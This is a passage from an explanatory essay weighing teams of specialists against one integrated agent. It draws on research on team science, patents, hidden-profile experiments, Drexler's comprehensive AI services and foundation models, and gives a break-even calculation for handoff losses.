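The average paper in science and engineering had 1.9 authors in 1955 and 3.5 in 2000. Bigger laboratories and more expensive equipment can't be the whole reason, because the share of papers written by teams also rose over the same period in the social sciences, from 17.5% to 51.5%, and in mathematics, from 19% to 57%. The arts and humanities were the only field in which single authors still wrote over 90% of papers.

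Team papers also receive more citations. In science and engineering, they had 1.7 times as many as solo papers in 1955 and 2.1 times as many in 2000. Leaving out self-citations, which a team has more people to make, lowers the ratio by only 5 to 10%. The change was largest among the most cited papers. In the 1950s, a solo paper in science was more likely than a team paper to become one of them, but by 2000 a team paper was 6.3 times as likely as a solo paper to reach 1,000 citations.

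These ratios compare papers, though, and a team puts more people into each paper. Two-author science papers in the 1990s received 1.74 times as many citations as solo papers. If a joint paper takes each author as long as a solo paper would, two people working separately can write two papers in the time a joint paper takes, and those two papers receive 15% more citations in total. If a joint paper takes each author half as long, the pair can write two joint papers in that time and receive 74% more citations than they would separately. Publication records don't show how many hours anyone worked. The 6.3-fold advantage at 1,000 citations is harder to attribute to team size, because teams usually have far fewer than 6.3 authors.

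Selection could account for part of the citation gap between team and solo papers. A respected researcher attracts collaborators and grants, and might have been cited often even when working alone. Researchers may also keep their minor ideas for solo papers.

In data on over half a million patents, Singh and Fleming (2010) found that people who invented alone were less likely to produce a breakthrough and more likely to produce something very poor, especially if they belonged to no organisation. Their paper, *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, argued that colleagues reject more of the bad ideas and bring more knowledge that the group can combine into something new. But inventors outside any organisation usually also lack a laboratory and a budget, so they would probably do worse even if they teamed up with each other.

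Even if teams do cause better results, they could do so for several reasons. *The Grammar of Diverse Knowledge Combination in Teams* (Boudreau and Kaushik, 2024) separates three explanations for why varied knowledge might affect a team's innovations: members combine their ideas in new ways, each does the part they know best, or variety changes how they get along. It describes the causal evidence as limited. Which explanation is right matters here because an integrated agent could combine ideas without a team, but it would lose whatever a team gains by doing several jobs at once.

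### The burden of knowledge

Teams may have grown because individuals can no longer learn enough to work alone. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, Benjamin Jones (2008) argues that inventors must first learn what is already known, which takes longer as knowledge grows. They can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or learn a narrower field, which makes them depend on others. In his example, the microprocessor, Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. Federico Faggin knew how, and was possibly the only person in the world who did.

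Jones tested this with American patents from 1975 to 1999. He used three measures:

- Age at first invention shows roughly when an inventor's education ends. Among people who first appeared in the data after 1985 and between the ages of 25 and 35, the average rose by 0.66 years per decade.
- Specialisation is harder to observe, so Jones looked at how often solo inventors switched between 414 technological fields from one patent to the next. The probability fell by about three percentage points per decade, which he reads as a 6% rise in specialisation.
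- Team size is the number of inventors on a patent. It rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and it rose in every one of 36 broader categories.

He also compared different fields in the same period. To estimate how much knowledge an invention builds on, he counted the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on back through the data. Inventions with larger citation trees had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, while patents for amusement devices, which include games, averaged 1.41. Yet inventors' average age at their first patent hardly varied between fields, and was about 29 in 31 of the 36 categories, from furniture to nuclear technology.

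This is surprising, because one would expect people to study for longer in fields with more to learn. Jones explains it with a model in which the cost of education is

E = (b × D)^ε,

where D is the depth of knowledge in a field, b is the breadth of it that an inventor learns, and ε, which is positive, sets how fast costs rise with learning. People choose their field. If one field demanded more study for the same income, fewer people would enter it, and those who did would face less competition and earn more. Incomes even out across fields, and in the model people then study for the same total time wherever they go. They deal with a deeper field by learning a smaller part of it.

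Suppose everyone has time to learn 10 units of knowledge. Covering a field with 20 units takes two people, and covering one with 40 units takes four. Studying longer would help only a little. If everyone learned 12 units, the 40-unit field would still need four people.

Becker and Murphy also expected specialisation to grow with knowledge, and Jones's patent data fit this, but the evidence has gaps. Jones used a website to look up inventors' birth dates and found a unique date for only about a quarter of them. He says these inventors are not a random sample, although adjusting for the differences he could observe changed his results little. His specialisation measure covers only people who still invented alone, and this group may have changed as teamwork spread. He also tracked a change over 25 years rather than comparing results. Inventors increasingly worked in teams, which fits his theory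 that they had to, but he doesn't show how well an inventor who knew the whole field would have done.

In *Is Scientific Genius Obsolete?*, Simonton argues that the best work in the natural sciences now comes from well-funded teams, and that no member could have done the research alone. He thinks an obscure patent clerk could probably no longer write three revolutionary papers in a year, as Einstein did in 1905. His piece is an essay rather than a study, and its main modern example is Stephen Wolfram, whose *A New Kind of Science* failed to start a revolution in 2002. If Simonton is right that no member could have done it alone, the reason is that each knows too little, and an agent with all their knowledge wouldn't have that problem.

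Individual scientists seem to gain by specialising. Researchers at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, studied more than 30,000 biomedical researchers and found that specialists had a significant and lasting advantage in career impact, according to the ETH Board's *The days of the generalist are gone*. Some of these specialists may have stayed in one field because they found a promising subject early and had no reason to leave it. Career impact also measures what one person gains, which can differ from what that person adds to other people's work, since someone who connects two specialists may contribute a lot to the result and get little of the credit.

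### Many fields in one person

Taylor and Greve (2006), in *Superman or the Fantastic Four?*, come closest to directly comparing an integrated agent with a team. They studied how the commercial success of comic books, which one person or a team can create, depended on the creators' experience in different genres, such as crime, fantasy and horror. Because they knew which genres each creator had worked in, they could compare one person who had worked in several with a team whose members had covered the same number between them.

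Teams produced more varied results, with more great successes and more great failures, but individuals made better use of a range of knowledge. According to Big Think's *Lateral thinking*, a talk that describes the study, a person who had worked in two genres was likely to do worse than a team of three who had each worked in one, but a person who had worked in more than four did better than a team with the same range. The talk recommends hiring a versatile individual if one is available and otherwise building a team.

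This supports premise 3, since the team had the same genres available and still got less out of them. It also easily passes the equal-resources test, because one person did better than several. According to the talk, the number of genres mattered more than any other factor the researchers considered.

Selection is a serious problem for this comparison, though. Publishers decide who gets to make comics, and someone whose first fantasy comic fails may never be offered a horror one. Creators who have worked in more than four genres have therefore passed this selection several times, while each member of a team of specialists may have passed it only once. The multi-genre creators may also have been more able from the start, since mental abilities are strongly correlated. To rule out selection, a researcher would need to assign genres to creators at random, or at least follow the same creators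 as they gained experience.

It would also help to know whether scientists are generalists by temperament or become generalists for a few years when it is useful. Risha, Lin and colleagues note in *The Death of Renaissance Scientist* that hardly anybody had checked this, and they examine it in the careers of 2.3 million scholars. If range is a stable trait, comparisons between generalists and specialists are largely comparisons between different sorts of people, but if it changes over a career, researchers can compare people with their earlier selves.

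Generalists may be useful inside teams as well. Melero and Palomeras (2012), in *The renaissance of the "renaissance man"?*, followed inventors in the electrical and electronics industry through their patents. Teams that included generalists outperformed teams that relied on a diverse set of specialists. The published version, *The Renaissance Man is not dead!* (2015), compares teams with the same total variety of knowledge. For example, a team can cover circuits, materials and software with one expert in each, or with some people who know about two of them. Someone who knows about two fields can see where they meet and explain each specialist's work to the other.

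Melero and Palomeras expect generalists to help most when nobody can tell in advance which knowledge an invention will need, but they accept that less depth can hold back a team of generalists. Their result is about who belongs in a team and is not evidence for working alone. Selection may matter too, because inventors who have patented in several fields have shown that they can learn new ones, and such people might improve any team.

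Similarly, a business professor at the University of Southern California writes in Fortune's *Stop underestimating the role of generalists in innovation* (2021) that new technology led to the most new knowledge, on the widest range of topics, in teams with both generalists and specialists. This evidence is useful because a new technology arrives for everyone at once, whatever their ability. But its arrival doesn't determine who is a generalist, so the mixed teams could still have had better people.

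### Work that is hard to divide

The findings for lone inventors and for versatile comic-book creators seem to conflict, possibly because some work splits easily into parts and some doesn't. Chan, Mihm and Sosa (2021), in *Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions*, tested this with American patents from 1985 to 2009, using both utility patents, which protect how something works, and design patents, which protect how it looks. Engineers can often develop an engine and a gearbox separately once they agree on how the two connect, but it is much harder for one person to choose a chair's legs while another chooses its back.

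Working alone reduced the chance of a breakthrough for utility patents, as Singh and Fleming had found, but not for design patents. The same pattern appeared within utility patents, where lone inventors did relatively better on inventions that were hard to divide. Teams appeared to have higher coordination costs on these.

This result is some of the best evidence that coordination costs determine when one person does better than a team. It is also harder to explain by selection than the other patent results. If teams did better only because their members were more able, they should do better on every kind of invention. Selection could still explain the result if it worked differently for each kind, for instance if the best designers preferred to work alone and the best engineers didn't, but that is a more complicated explanation.

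The study also found that lone inventors gained more than teams did from having collaborated in the past, and that these past collaborations could put them ahead of teams on work that was hard to divide. Perhaps they learned their colleagues' skills and could then use them without discussing every decision. Or perhaps good teams only accept good inventors, so past collaboration is a sign of ability.

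Experimenters can avoid much of this uncertainty because they decide who works alone. Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals* describes an experiment in which 1,231 people did 20 tasks, either alone or in groups of three or six. Depending on the task, results ranged from the strongest individual beating the team by a factor of three to the team doing 60% better. The researchers, led by Xinlan Emily Hu, described each task by 24 features and found that these helped predict whether the individual or the team would do better.

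The most useful predictor of how well groups did was whether people could check an answer. Groups were good at making words from letters, because everyone can see at once when somebody has found a word. They were bad at writing and choosing a product slogan, because nobody can prove that one slogan is best and the members argue. Both tasks are creative, so a job's need for creativity is a poor guide to whether it needs a team. Larger groups did better on only some tasks.

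Comparing teams with the strongest individual sets a high standard, since an employer seldom knows beforehand who that will be. The tasks also had to be short enough for an experiment, and nobody had to spend years learning a skill first, so the results are better evidence of what is lost by working together than of what is gained by specialising.

### Small teams and new directions

Citation counts show how much attention a paper received, but not whether it changed the direction of research. In 2019, Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans tried to measure this for more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects. Their *disruption* score is

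D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ).

Here nᵢ is the number of later works that cite the new paper but none of its references, nⱼ is the number that cite both, and nₖ is the number that cite its references but not the paper itself. D approaches 1 when a paper replaces earlier work, because later authors cite it without citing its sources, and −1 when it extends earlier work, because they cite both.

Small teams had higher scores, and large teams tended to develop ideas that already existed. Wu and his colleagues dealt with selection better than most researchers by comparing the same people in teams of different sizes. Most of the effect remained, so unconventional people's preference for small teams can explain only part of it.

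Later critics mostly attacked the disruption measure, D. Suppose that 100 later papers are relevant, of which 30 cite only the new paper, 20 cite both it and its sources, and 50 cite only the sources. D is then 0.1. If reference lists get longer, and 10 of the 30 papers now also cite one of the older sources, D falls to −0.1, although the new paper has not changed. Reference lists and teams grew over the same decades, so their effects are easy to confuse. When Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli reanalysed the scores with this in mind, they found that the link between team size and disruption was very small, and that it turned positive for teams of eight or more.

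The original finding is therefore weak evidence for working in small teams, and even weaker evidence for working alone, because a small team can still consist of three specialists.

### How groups lose what their members know

The psychologist Ivan Steiner gave the usual account of why groups disappoint in his 1972 book *Group Process and Productivity*. He wrote it as an equation:

actual productivity = potential productivity − losses from faulty process.

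A group's potential productivity is what its members could achieve if they used their abilities perfectly, and it depends on the task. If only one person needs to find the answer, the group's potential is that of its best member. If everybody has to finish, as when climbers are roped together, the group can go only as fast as its slowest member. These are the maximum and minimum forms again, applied to people instead of skills. *Process loss* is the amount by which a group's actual productivity falls short of its potential.

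Groups can lose output through poor coordination and weaker effort. In a classic experiment by the French engineer Max Ringelmann, eight people pulling on a rope together managed only about half the total force they could produce separately. They may have pulled at slightly different moments, or each may have relied on the others. In 1974, Alan Ingham and colleagues separated the effects of coordination and effort by asking helpers to stand behind a participant and only pretend to pull. Only the participant was really pulling, so poor coordination could not reduce the force, but participants still pulled less hard than when they knew they were alone.

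A group can also fail to use what its members know. Suppose three people are choosing between two candidates for a job. Candidate A has six strengths and candidate B has three. Each person knows all of B's strengths but only two of A's, and each knows a different two. Before they talk, all three therefore prefer B, by three strengths to two. If they pooled what they know, they would see that A is ahead by six to three. Psychologists call this a *hidden profile*, because no member alone can see that A is better.

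Garold Stasser and William Titus ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in 1985. Groups of four students chose a student president from three imaginary candidates. When every member had all the information, 83% of groups chose the best candidate. When the experimenters divided the information so that most members initially preferred someone else, fewer than a quarter of groups did. The groups spent most of their time on facts that everyone already knew. Such facts are more likely to come up because any member can mention them, and people tend to look for facts that support their initial choice.

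Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies with 3,189 groups in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups with a hidden profile, where the information needed to find the best solution was split among members, were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had the full information. Groups also mentioned far more of the information everyone had than of the information only one member had. Those that brought up more of what only one member knew made better decisions.

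These results are the clearest evidence that a group can have all the necessary knowledge and still not use it. Selection can't explain them, because the experimenters decided who knew what. One person with the same facts would have them all in one memory.

The problem is probably smaller in real teams than in the experiments. The experimenters arranged the facts so that everyone would start out wrong, and the members were usually strangers who didn't know that the others had different information. A card-game designer knows that the printer knows more about printing, and will ask. The danger is greater for facts that nobody realises are relevant, such as the effect of a rule on the price of a print run.

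### Individuals and teams with AI at Procter & Gamble

In a field experiment published in 2025, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, spend a day developing new product ideas for their own part of the company. The researchers randomly assigned some to work alone and others to work in pairs, with one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. They also randomly chose who could use an AI assistant built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. Judges then rated the proposals.

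| Who did the work | Average quality compared with one person without AI |
|---|---|
| Two people without AI | +0.24 standard deviations |
| One person with AI | +0.37 standard deviations |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 standard deviations |

A second person with different expertise improved the work, and so did AI. One person with AI did at least as well as a pair without it. Once people had AI, adding a colleague made almost no difference to average quality, although pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top tenth.

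The random assignment rules out selection, but a pair still uses twice as much labour as one person. If the two people worked separately and the company kept the better proposal, it would also have one good proposal from two people's work. The better of two proposals is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean if quality is normally distributed, more than twice the gain from working together. The company could get that gain only if its managers could tell which proposal was better. Many of the pairs had also never worked together before, and an experienced pair might lose less to coordination.

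AI also changed the content of the proposals. Without it, people from research and development suggested more technical ideas and people from the commercial side suggested more commercial ones, but with it both groups produced balanced proposals. The assistant seems to have supplied some of what a colleague from the other department would have known, which brings one person closer to being an integrated agent for this kind of task. This result doesn't show that the participants had acquired the other department's skills, because they only had to propose products, and a proposal can sound balanced even when its author couldn't do half the work needed to make and sell the product.

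## Whether one integrated system could exceed specialists

Inventors and comic-book creators can combine only as many skills as they have time to learn. A machine might combine many more, and writers on AI disagree about whether one such system would outperform a collection of specialised ones.

### When nobody knows which skills a problem needs

The economist Robin Hanson makes a case for polymaths, people who are expert in far more areas than most. If a problem falls within one specialty, he says, a specialist should work on it. If it falls across a few known specialties, a team with a member from each will usually solve it, though slowly, because communication between people is much less efficient than communication within one mind. But when nobody knows which specialties are relevant, nobody knows whom to put on the team, and a polymath has a far better chance of solving the problem.

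Suppose a problem needs two of 20 fields, and nobody knows which two. Of the 190 possible pairs, a team of four specialists covers six, or 3%, while a polymath with ten fields covers 45, or 24%. Ten specialists would cover the same 45 pairs, but two of them would have to discover that each knows half of the answer.

Hanson thinks specialists often won't accept that a problem needs other fields' tools as well as their own. They can see where their own tools apply, but they know too little about other fields to judge an outsider's claim that other tools apply too, so each group offers its own help and discounts everyone else's. A long record of success by mixed teams might persuade them, but unusual problems have no such record. The hidden-profile experiments found a similar failure with much simpler facts.

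Hanson later added that a person must integrate their areas of expertise as well as acquire them, for instance by working out whether one theory is a special case of another. Someone who knows both epidemiology and marketing might notice that similar equations describe the spread of a disease and of a fashion.

Hanson gives no data, but in his argument, combining skills in one agent does more than save time on meetings. A team that doesn't know it needs a statistician gets no benefit from statistics, however easily its members communicate. He also compared a polymath's advantage over ordinary people to ordinary people's advantage over computers, which at the time had a narrow range of methods and knowledge. Language models now have a broad range because they learn from text on almost every subject, but that doesn't mean they integrate what they learn.

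### Why people trade

In the LessWrong post *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, Gietelink Oldenziel argues that people specialise and trade because they can't merge their minds. They learn slowly, lose information when they explain things, and can't practise law and medicine at the same time. Markets and contracts help them work around these limits. An AI that had learned contract law could pass on the skill by copying its parameters. He thinks such systems would have little reason to stay separate, and so little reason to trade.

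Some of these limits would remain in a different form. A copy that practises medicine while the original practises law needs its own computer, so the two still compete for hardware. One reader compared copying a skill to copying code from another program. This is useful, but adapting the code takes a lot of work, and the code may contain something harmful.

Gietelink Oldenziel also appeals to mathematical models of intelligence such as Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that combines every possible computable predictor. He takes them to suggest that one can merge many minds into one that is almost as good as any of them at any task. A simple version shows how this works. Take N predictors and average the probabilities they give to a whole sequence of events x:

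P(x) = (P₁(x) + P₂(x) + … + P_N(x)) / N.

This average is at least 1/N of the probability that the best predictor gave. If we measure errors in bits, where an event with a predicted probability of one half adds one bit of error, the average does at most log₂ N bits worse than the best predictor. With 1,024 predictors, that is at most ten bits in total, however long the sequence is.

This guarantee is strong, but it requires running all 1,024 predictors, and no computer could run the full Solomonoff version. The merged system is also guaranteed only to nearly match its best member. A team of specialists can do things that its best member can't, so matching that member isn't enough to beat the team.

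Gietelink Oldenziel was replying to Krier, who criticized the "single genius model". Besides citing limits on computation and context (the text that a model can attend to at once), Krier argued that most innovations come from cooperation and competition rather than from one genius, and that most of AI's value will come from products rather than models. Gietelink Oldenziel answered that a general system can learn to make products, as people do. He regards human collaboration as a workaround for small brains and short lives, which would make its past success weak evidence about minds without those limits.

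His answer on context is weaker. He points out that the leading general models are the best AI systems at nearly every task, with a few exceptions such as Go, so developers have little reason to train many separate ones. But a model can be the best at both law and chemistry and still be unable to fit a large lawsuit and a large chemistry project in its context at the same time. Several readers raised this problem, and one said that giving an AI the context for a job in effect turns it into a specialist.

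Gietelink Oldenziel replied that every system must be told which job to do, but one system could hold the experience for many jobs and switch between them. He expected each job to require little information specific to it. Most people become competent in a new job within six months to three years, and they spend part of that time learning general professional skills that an AI would already have. His critic expected a model that could learn any single job quickly, but not one that knew all of them at once, because important new information would grow at least as fast as a model's capacity to absorb it. Neither had figures for that growth. The answer may also differ between jobs, since a translator needs little private information about a client, while a manager may need information built up over years.

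### Drexler's services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes comprehensive AI services, a way to get general ability without building a general agent. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a part, and some services develop new services or coordinate existing ones. In Drexler's view, the collection can eventually do anything a single general agent could, so there is no compelling practical reason to build the agent.

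Drexler's main argument is that knowledge comes in largely unrelated blocks. A company that runs a chemical plant needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations. Different people can learn these in parallel, and he sees little benefit in merging their daily work. A coordinator needs only a limited part of what each specialist knows. A single system that did all of the work would have to reproduce the same divisions internally, where nobody could inspect them.

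He cites a translation system from 2017 in which one component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks. The small networks had the same design but came to specialise in different aspects of language during training. This is good evidence that specialisation can be useful even within one task. It is weaker evidence against integration, because the developers trained the whole system together and a user would call it one model.

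Drexler agrees with Gietelink Oldenziel that machines can copy skills easily, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. If a thousand self-driving cars pool their experience, they gather a given amount in a thousandth of the time, and each bears a thousandth of the training cost. Copying makes a good specialist service available everywhere, so a general agent doesn't need to learn the skill itself.

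Because Drexler defines the services as comprehensive, a general agent can't cover more tasks than they do, but it could still work better or cost less. His argument is most convincing for work like the chemical plant's, where a bookkeeper needs to know very little chemistry, and less convincing for the card game, where the four jobs affect each other.

### Training the parts together

In a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that systems trained *end to end* usually work better. In this approach, developers adjust all the parts together according to the final result, instead of building and testing each part separately. For example, a voice assistant might have one part that turns speech into text and another that answers the text. If the speaker sounds worried, that information is lost before it reaches the second part. End-to-end training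 can teach the first part to pass on whatever improves the answer, including tone of voice.

Shah said this approach had already won in computer vision and language processing and seemed to be winning in robotics. He expected collections of services to come first because they need less computation, but he thought a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. Drexler replied by email that people think a single agent would be more flexible or efficient because they can't see the machinery inside it. He argued that a general agent has to contain everything the services contain, so calling it one agent doesn't make it simpler.

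That reply addresses complexity better than performance, since two equally complex systems can differ in how well their parts work together. One of Shah's readers suggested a compromise in which several services, such as a translator and a keyboard's spelling corrector, share one language model and send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed that such mixtures were possible, but expected them to become harder to understand as the parts adapted to each other. Another reader proposed connecting the internal layers of two networks, one that plays a Mario game and one that translates Greek, and training them together. If the connections stayed weak, it would mean that neither skill helped much with the other.

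In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that all complex work can be divided into services. He gave the example of writing his comments, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind. That impression came from conversations and essays, drew on much of his other knowledge, and changed as he wrote, so he couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and another write the essay. Ngo accepted that a mind could have parts, but he objected to requiring that people specify each part's job, or at least understand how the parts communicate, because he thought people weren't clever enough to find the best divisions.

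Ngo also pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks. If many services need the same faculties, it may be more efficient to build them once in a single system. Something would also have to combine the services for each new task, however good they were. He thought this would take a broad understanding of the world, so the coordinating service would begin to resemble the general agent it was supposed to replace. He still expected services to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly all of them.

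### Foundation models and orchestrators

A month after Drexler's report, OpenAI published its language model GPT-2. Developers now usually start with a *foundation model*, trained on a very broad range of data, and then adapt it to particular tasks at much lower cost. This supports Ngo's point about shared faculties. Suppose it costs $1 trillion to build a system for each task from scratch, or $999 billion to build a general model and $1 billion to adapt it to each task. One task costs $1 trillion either way, but ten tasks cost $10 trillion from scratch and about $1.01 trillion with the general model.

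Drexler accepted four years later that language models had significantly weakened, but not refuted, his claim that general agents are more complicated. He also noted that general models make specialisation easier. Foundation models favour integration during training, but specialists can still have an advantage in use because a large general model costs more to run. A company that only needs translation, for example, can use a smaller model and pay less per page.

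In a 2025 essay, *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler argues that AI is making specialists more attractive again. Developers usually train larger models on proportionally more text, so training computation grows with the square of a model's size. The computation used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could instead train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. Together, the smaller models would have 10 or 100 times as many parameters and do 10 to 100 times as much work per dollar.

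Models trained on different specialties would still need much of the same general knowledge. If half of each 50-billion-parameter model stores the same basics, the hundred models together hold about five times as much distinct knowledge as the large one, instead of ten. The very small models might have room for little beyond the basics. A fast, cheap specialist also doesn't help with a problem that needs several kinds of knowledge at once and that nobody can divide.

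Drexler thinks the main obstacles to using many specialists were expertise and coordination, not computation. Few people knew both how to train models and a field such as medicine or chemistry, and someone had to choose the right specialist and keep track of the work. AI systems can now help with all of this. *Orchestrating Intelligence* gives the example of Biomni, in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. Drexler sees the large general model as a specialist in coordination, which needs to know what to ask but doesn't need to know all the answers.

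This might also solve Hanson's problem, since a coordinator with a little knowledge of every field could notice that a question needs a statistician. But Hanson's polymaths succeed because they understand several fields well enough to see how they fit together, and a coordinator without that depth might miss some of the connections.

### A break-even calculation

A simple model shows how good an integrated agent has to be. Suppose a project needs four skills that multiply, and set the specialists' level in each skill to 1. The work passes between specialists three times and loses 10% of its value each time. The team produces 0.9³, or 0.729. An integrated agent with a fraction s of the specialists' level in every skill produces s⁴, so it wins if

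s > 0.729^(1/4) = 0.9^0.75 ≈ 0.924.

The agent can therefore be up to about 7.6% worse than the specialists at everything and still beat them. More generally, with n skills, h handoffs and a loss of c at each handoff, it breaks even at

s = (1 − c)^(h/n).

| Loss at each handoff | Two skills, one handoff | Four skills, three handoffs | Eight skills, seven handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99.0% | 98.5% | 98.2% |
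| 10% | 94.9% | 92.4% | 91.2% |
| 30% | 83.7% | 76.5% | 73.2% |

How good the integrated agent must be to beat the team depends much more on the loss at each handoff than on the number of skills, because each extra skill adds both a handoff for the team and another task the agent may do worse than a specialist. If there is one fewer handoff than there are skills and the team loses 10% at each handoff, the agent always needs more than 90% of the specialists' level, however many skills the project has.

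If the number of skills stays the same, more handoffs between specialists favor the integrated agent. If each of the four specialists has to consult each of the others once, there are six handoffs, and the agent needs only 85%. With twelve handoffs, it needs 73%. An integrated agent therefore has the best chance of exceeding specialists on projects like Ngo's essay, where a change to one part keeps requiring changes to others.

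The agent doesn't have to be equally good at everything to match the team. With the original three handoffs, it could equal the specialists in three skills and reach only 73% of their level in the fourth. But if it reaches only 50% of their level in one skill, it has to be 13% better than they are in each of the other three. A system with one serious weakness will usually lose to a team, even if its other skills are excellent.

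The multiplicative model also penalizes the integrated agent fairly heavily, because four small weaknesses compound. In a weakest-link model where the team keeps 0.729 of its output, the agent needs only 73% in every skill.

Costs can reverse the result. If the integrated agent uses 20% more computation per project than the whole team of specialists, it must produce 20% more value to break even, which raises the required skill level from 92% to 97%. If the specialists are small models that cost a tenth as much to run, as in Drexler's essay, the agent would have to be 64% better than they are in every skill to match their value per dollar. The 64% figure applies only if ten mediocre products are worth as much as one that is ten times as good. In the kind of work Kremer describes, where two mediocre chefs can't replace a good one, the cheap specialists would have a smaller advantage.

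At best, an agent that matches the specialists in all four skills and costs the same produces 37% more than they do. The gain could be larger if Hanson's argument holds. Suppose that one project in five depends on a connection that no specialist would notice, and the team gets nothing from those projects. The team's average falls to 0.583, and an integrated agent that always notices the connection needs only 87% of the specialists' level to match the team. An agent that has the skills but hasn't integrated them may miss the connection too, in which case it again needs 92%.

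### One agent, many copies or one organisation

People who say that one system could do everything may mean one running agent, many copies of one model, or a whole organisation. The break-even calculation applies to one running agent, which keeps all its work in a single memory and so has no handoffs.

Copies of a model have the same skills, but they don't share what each has read and done since it started. Suppose the model has 95% of the specialists' level in all four skills. One copy doing the whole project produces 0.81, which beats the team's 0.73. If four copies divide the project by skill and lose 10% at each of three handoffs, they produce 0.59, because they have the same handoff losses as the specialists and slightly weaker skills. To beat the specialists, they would have to lose less than about 3.6% at each handoff.

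Copies can avoid this if they each take a whole project. When a project is too big for one agent, copies can also divide it more freely than specialists, who have to divide it by skill. For example, three copies could each design, draw and price one expansion pack for a large card game, and they would only have to agree on the rules and style that the packs share.

Copies may not be able to share what they know as easily as Gietelink Oldenziel expects. One of his readers pointed out that an agent can paste its context into another's, but the receiving context eventually fills up. Another noted that if copies learn by changing their own parameters, they may become too different to exchange skills. Developers could then duplicate a whole agent but not merge what two agents had learned. Gietelink Oldenziel replied that a summary is usually enough, and that AI systems might one day exchange internal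 states instead of text. But a summary works when its writer knows what the reader will need, and Hanson's hard problems are those where nobody knows this in advance.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its most-used internal platform at any given time in August (Raj, *AI is now building AI*). If each agent had to coordinate with every other, there would be about 450 million channels. Most were presumably working on separate tasks, but if each wrote a hundred-word note about what it had learned, the notes would still total three million words, about the length of thirty novels.

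Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development by the company's own measure, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* explains that at the "leads" level, AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic said that Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. Neither report describes how the copies of Claude share information or how much they lose by dividing their work, so the figures don't show whether they behave more like one mind or like a large staff.

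Anthropic as a whole is a system in the third sense. People supervise the work, and automated monitors check every action the platform's agents take, usually within seconds. Drexler's collection of services would also be one system in this sense, because a coordinating service could give users a single, seamless interface. Users might think they were dealing with one very capable agent, but the work would still pass between specialists.

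## What it costs to combine skills inside one system

An integrated agent avoids handoffs between specialists, but it has four integration costs of its own:

- *Capacity*: a model has a limited number of parameters in which to store what it learns.
- *Interference*: training in one skill can make another skill worse.
- *Selection*: the agent has to recognise which of its skills a problem needs.
- *Composition*: the agent may have to combine skills that it has never practised together.

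Developers deal with capacity and interference mostly while they build a system, but selection and composition can cause problems every time someone uses it. Premise 4 holds only if these four problems together are a smaller burden than coordination is for a team.

### Capacity

Some skills take up more of a model's capacity than others. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) compares a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi with two larger ones, before any of them had specialised training. On a test of short factual questions, Xiaomi's model, with 309 billion parameters, scored 20.6%, DeepSeek-V3.1, with 671 billion, scored 26.3%, and Kimi-K2, with 1,043 billion, scored 35.3%. Xiaomi's model did best of the three in competition mathematics. Xiaomi attributes the weak factual score to the model's size. The models also had different training data, so size may not be the whole reason, but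 a link between size and factual knowledge is plausible. A skill that relies mainly on general reasoning may need little extra capacity, while one that relies on thousands of separate facts, such as contract law, needs capacity of its own.

A model can have many more parameters without needing much more computation. Much like the 2017 translation system that Drexler cited, Xiaomi's model sends each piece of text through a few of its many small networks, so it uses only 15 billion of its parameters at a time, or about 5%. The largest model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) uses 49 billion out of 1.6 trillion, or 3%. The unused parameters still take up memory.

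### The case for specialists

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that developers should stop aiming for one system that can do everything. They would rather measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks, and they expect the best results from specialists.

Goldfeder and colleagues draw part of their case from biology. An organism that can live in many environments has some traits suited to each, but never the ideal combination for any of them, and a change that helps in one niche often hurts in another. Machine learning has a similar problem called *negative transfer*, in which tasks make each other worse because they compete for the same parameters or push them in opposite directions. Tasks that share some structure can still help each other during training. They also point to AlphaFold, which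 greatly improved predictions of protein shapes because its developers designed everything around that one problem. They conclude that the AI that predicts protein shapes should not be the same one that does our laundry.

They are probably right about proteins and laundry, but hardly any project needs both. When a project does need several skills together, the combination itself has value.

They also compare one broad system with one specialist that has the same resources, whereas measuring returns beyond specialists requires comparing it with the whole team. A single system, like a foundation model, has to learn shared basics only once, while separately trained specialists each have to learn them. If the skills share nothing, this advantage disappears, and any interference makes the single system worse than the team. The strong correlations between models' benchmark scores are a reason to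 expect that skills share some basics, although the correlations could have other causes.

Goldfeder and colleagues also concede that a system that folds both proteins and laundry could match the protein specialist if it specialised internally, for instance by sending each task to different parameters. An integrated agent can specialise this way and still share its memory across tasks. Their argument is therefore strongest against systems that use every parameter for every task.

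### The no-free-lunch theorem

Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to the *no-free-lunch theorem*, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. It concerns search, where an algorithm tries options one at a time and sees how good each one is. For any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

Σ P(d | f, m, a₁) = Σ P(d | f, m, a₂).

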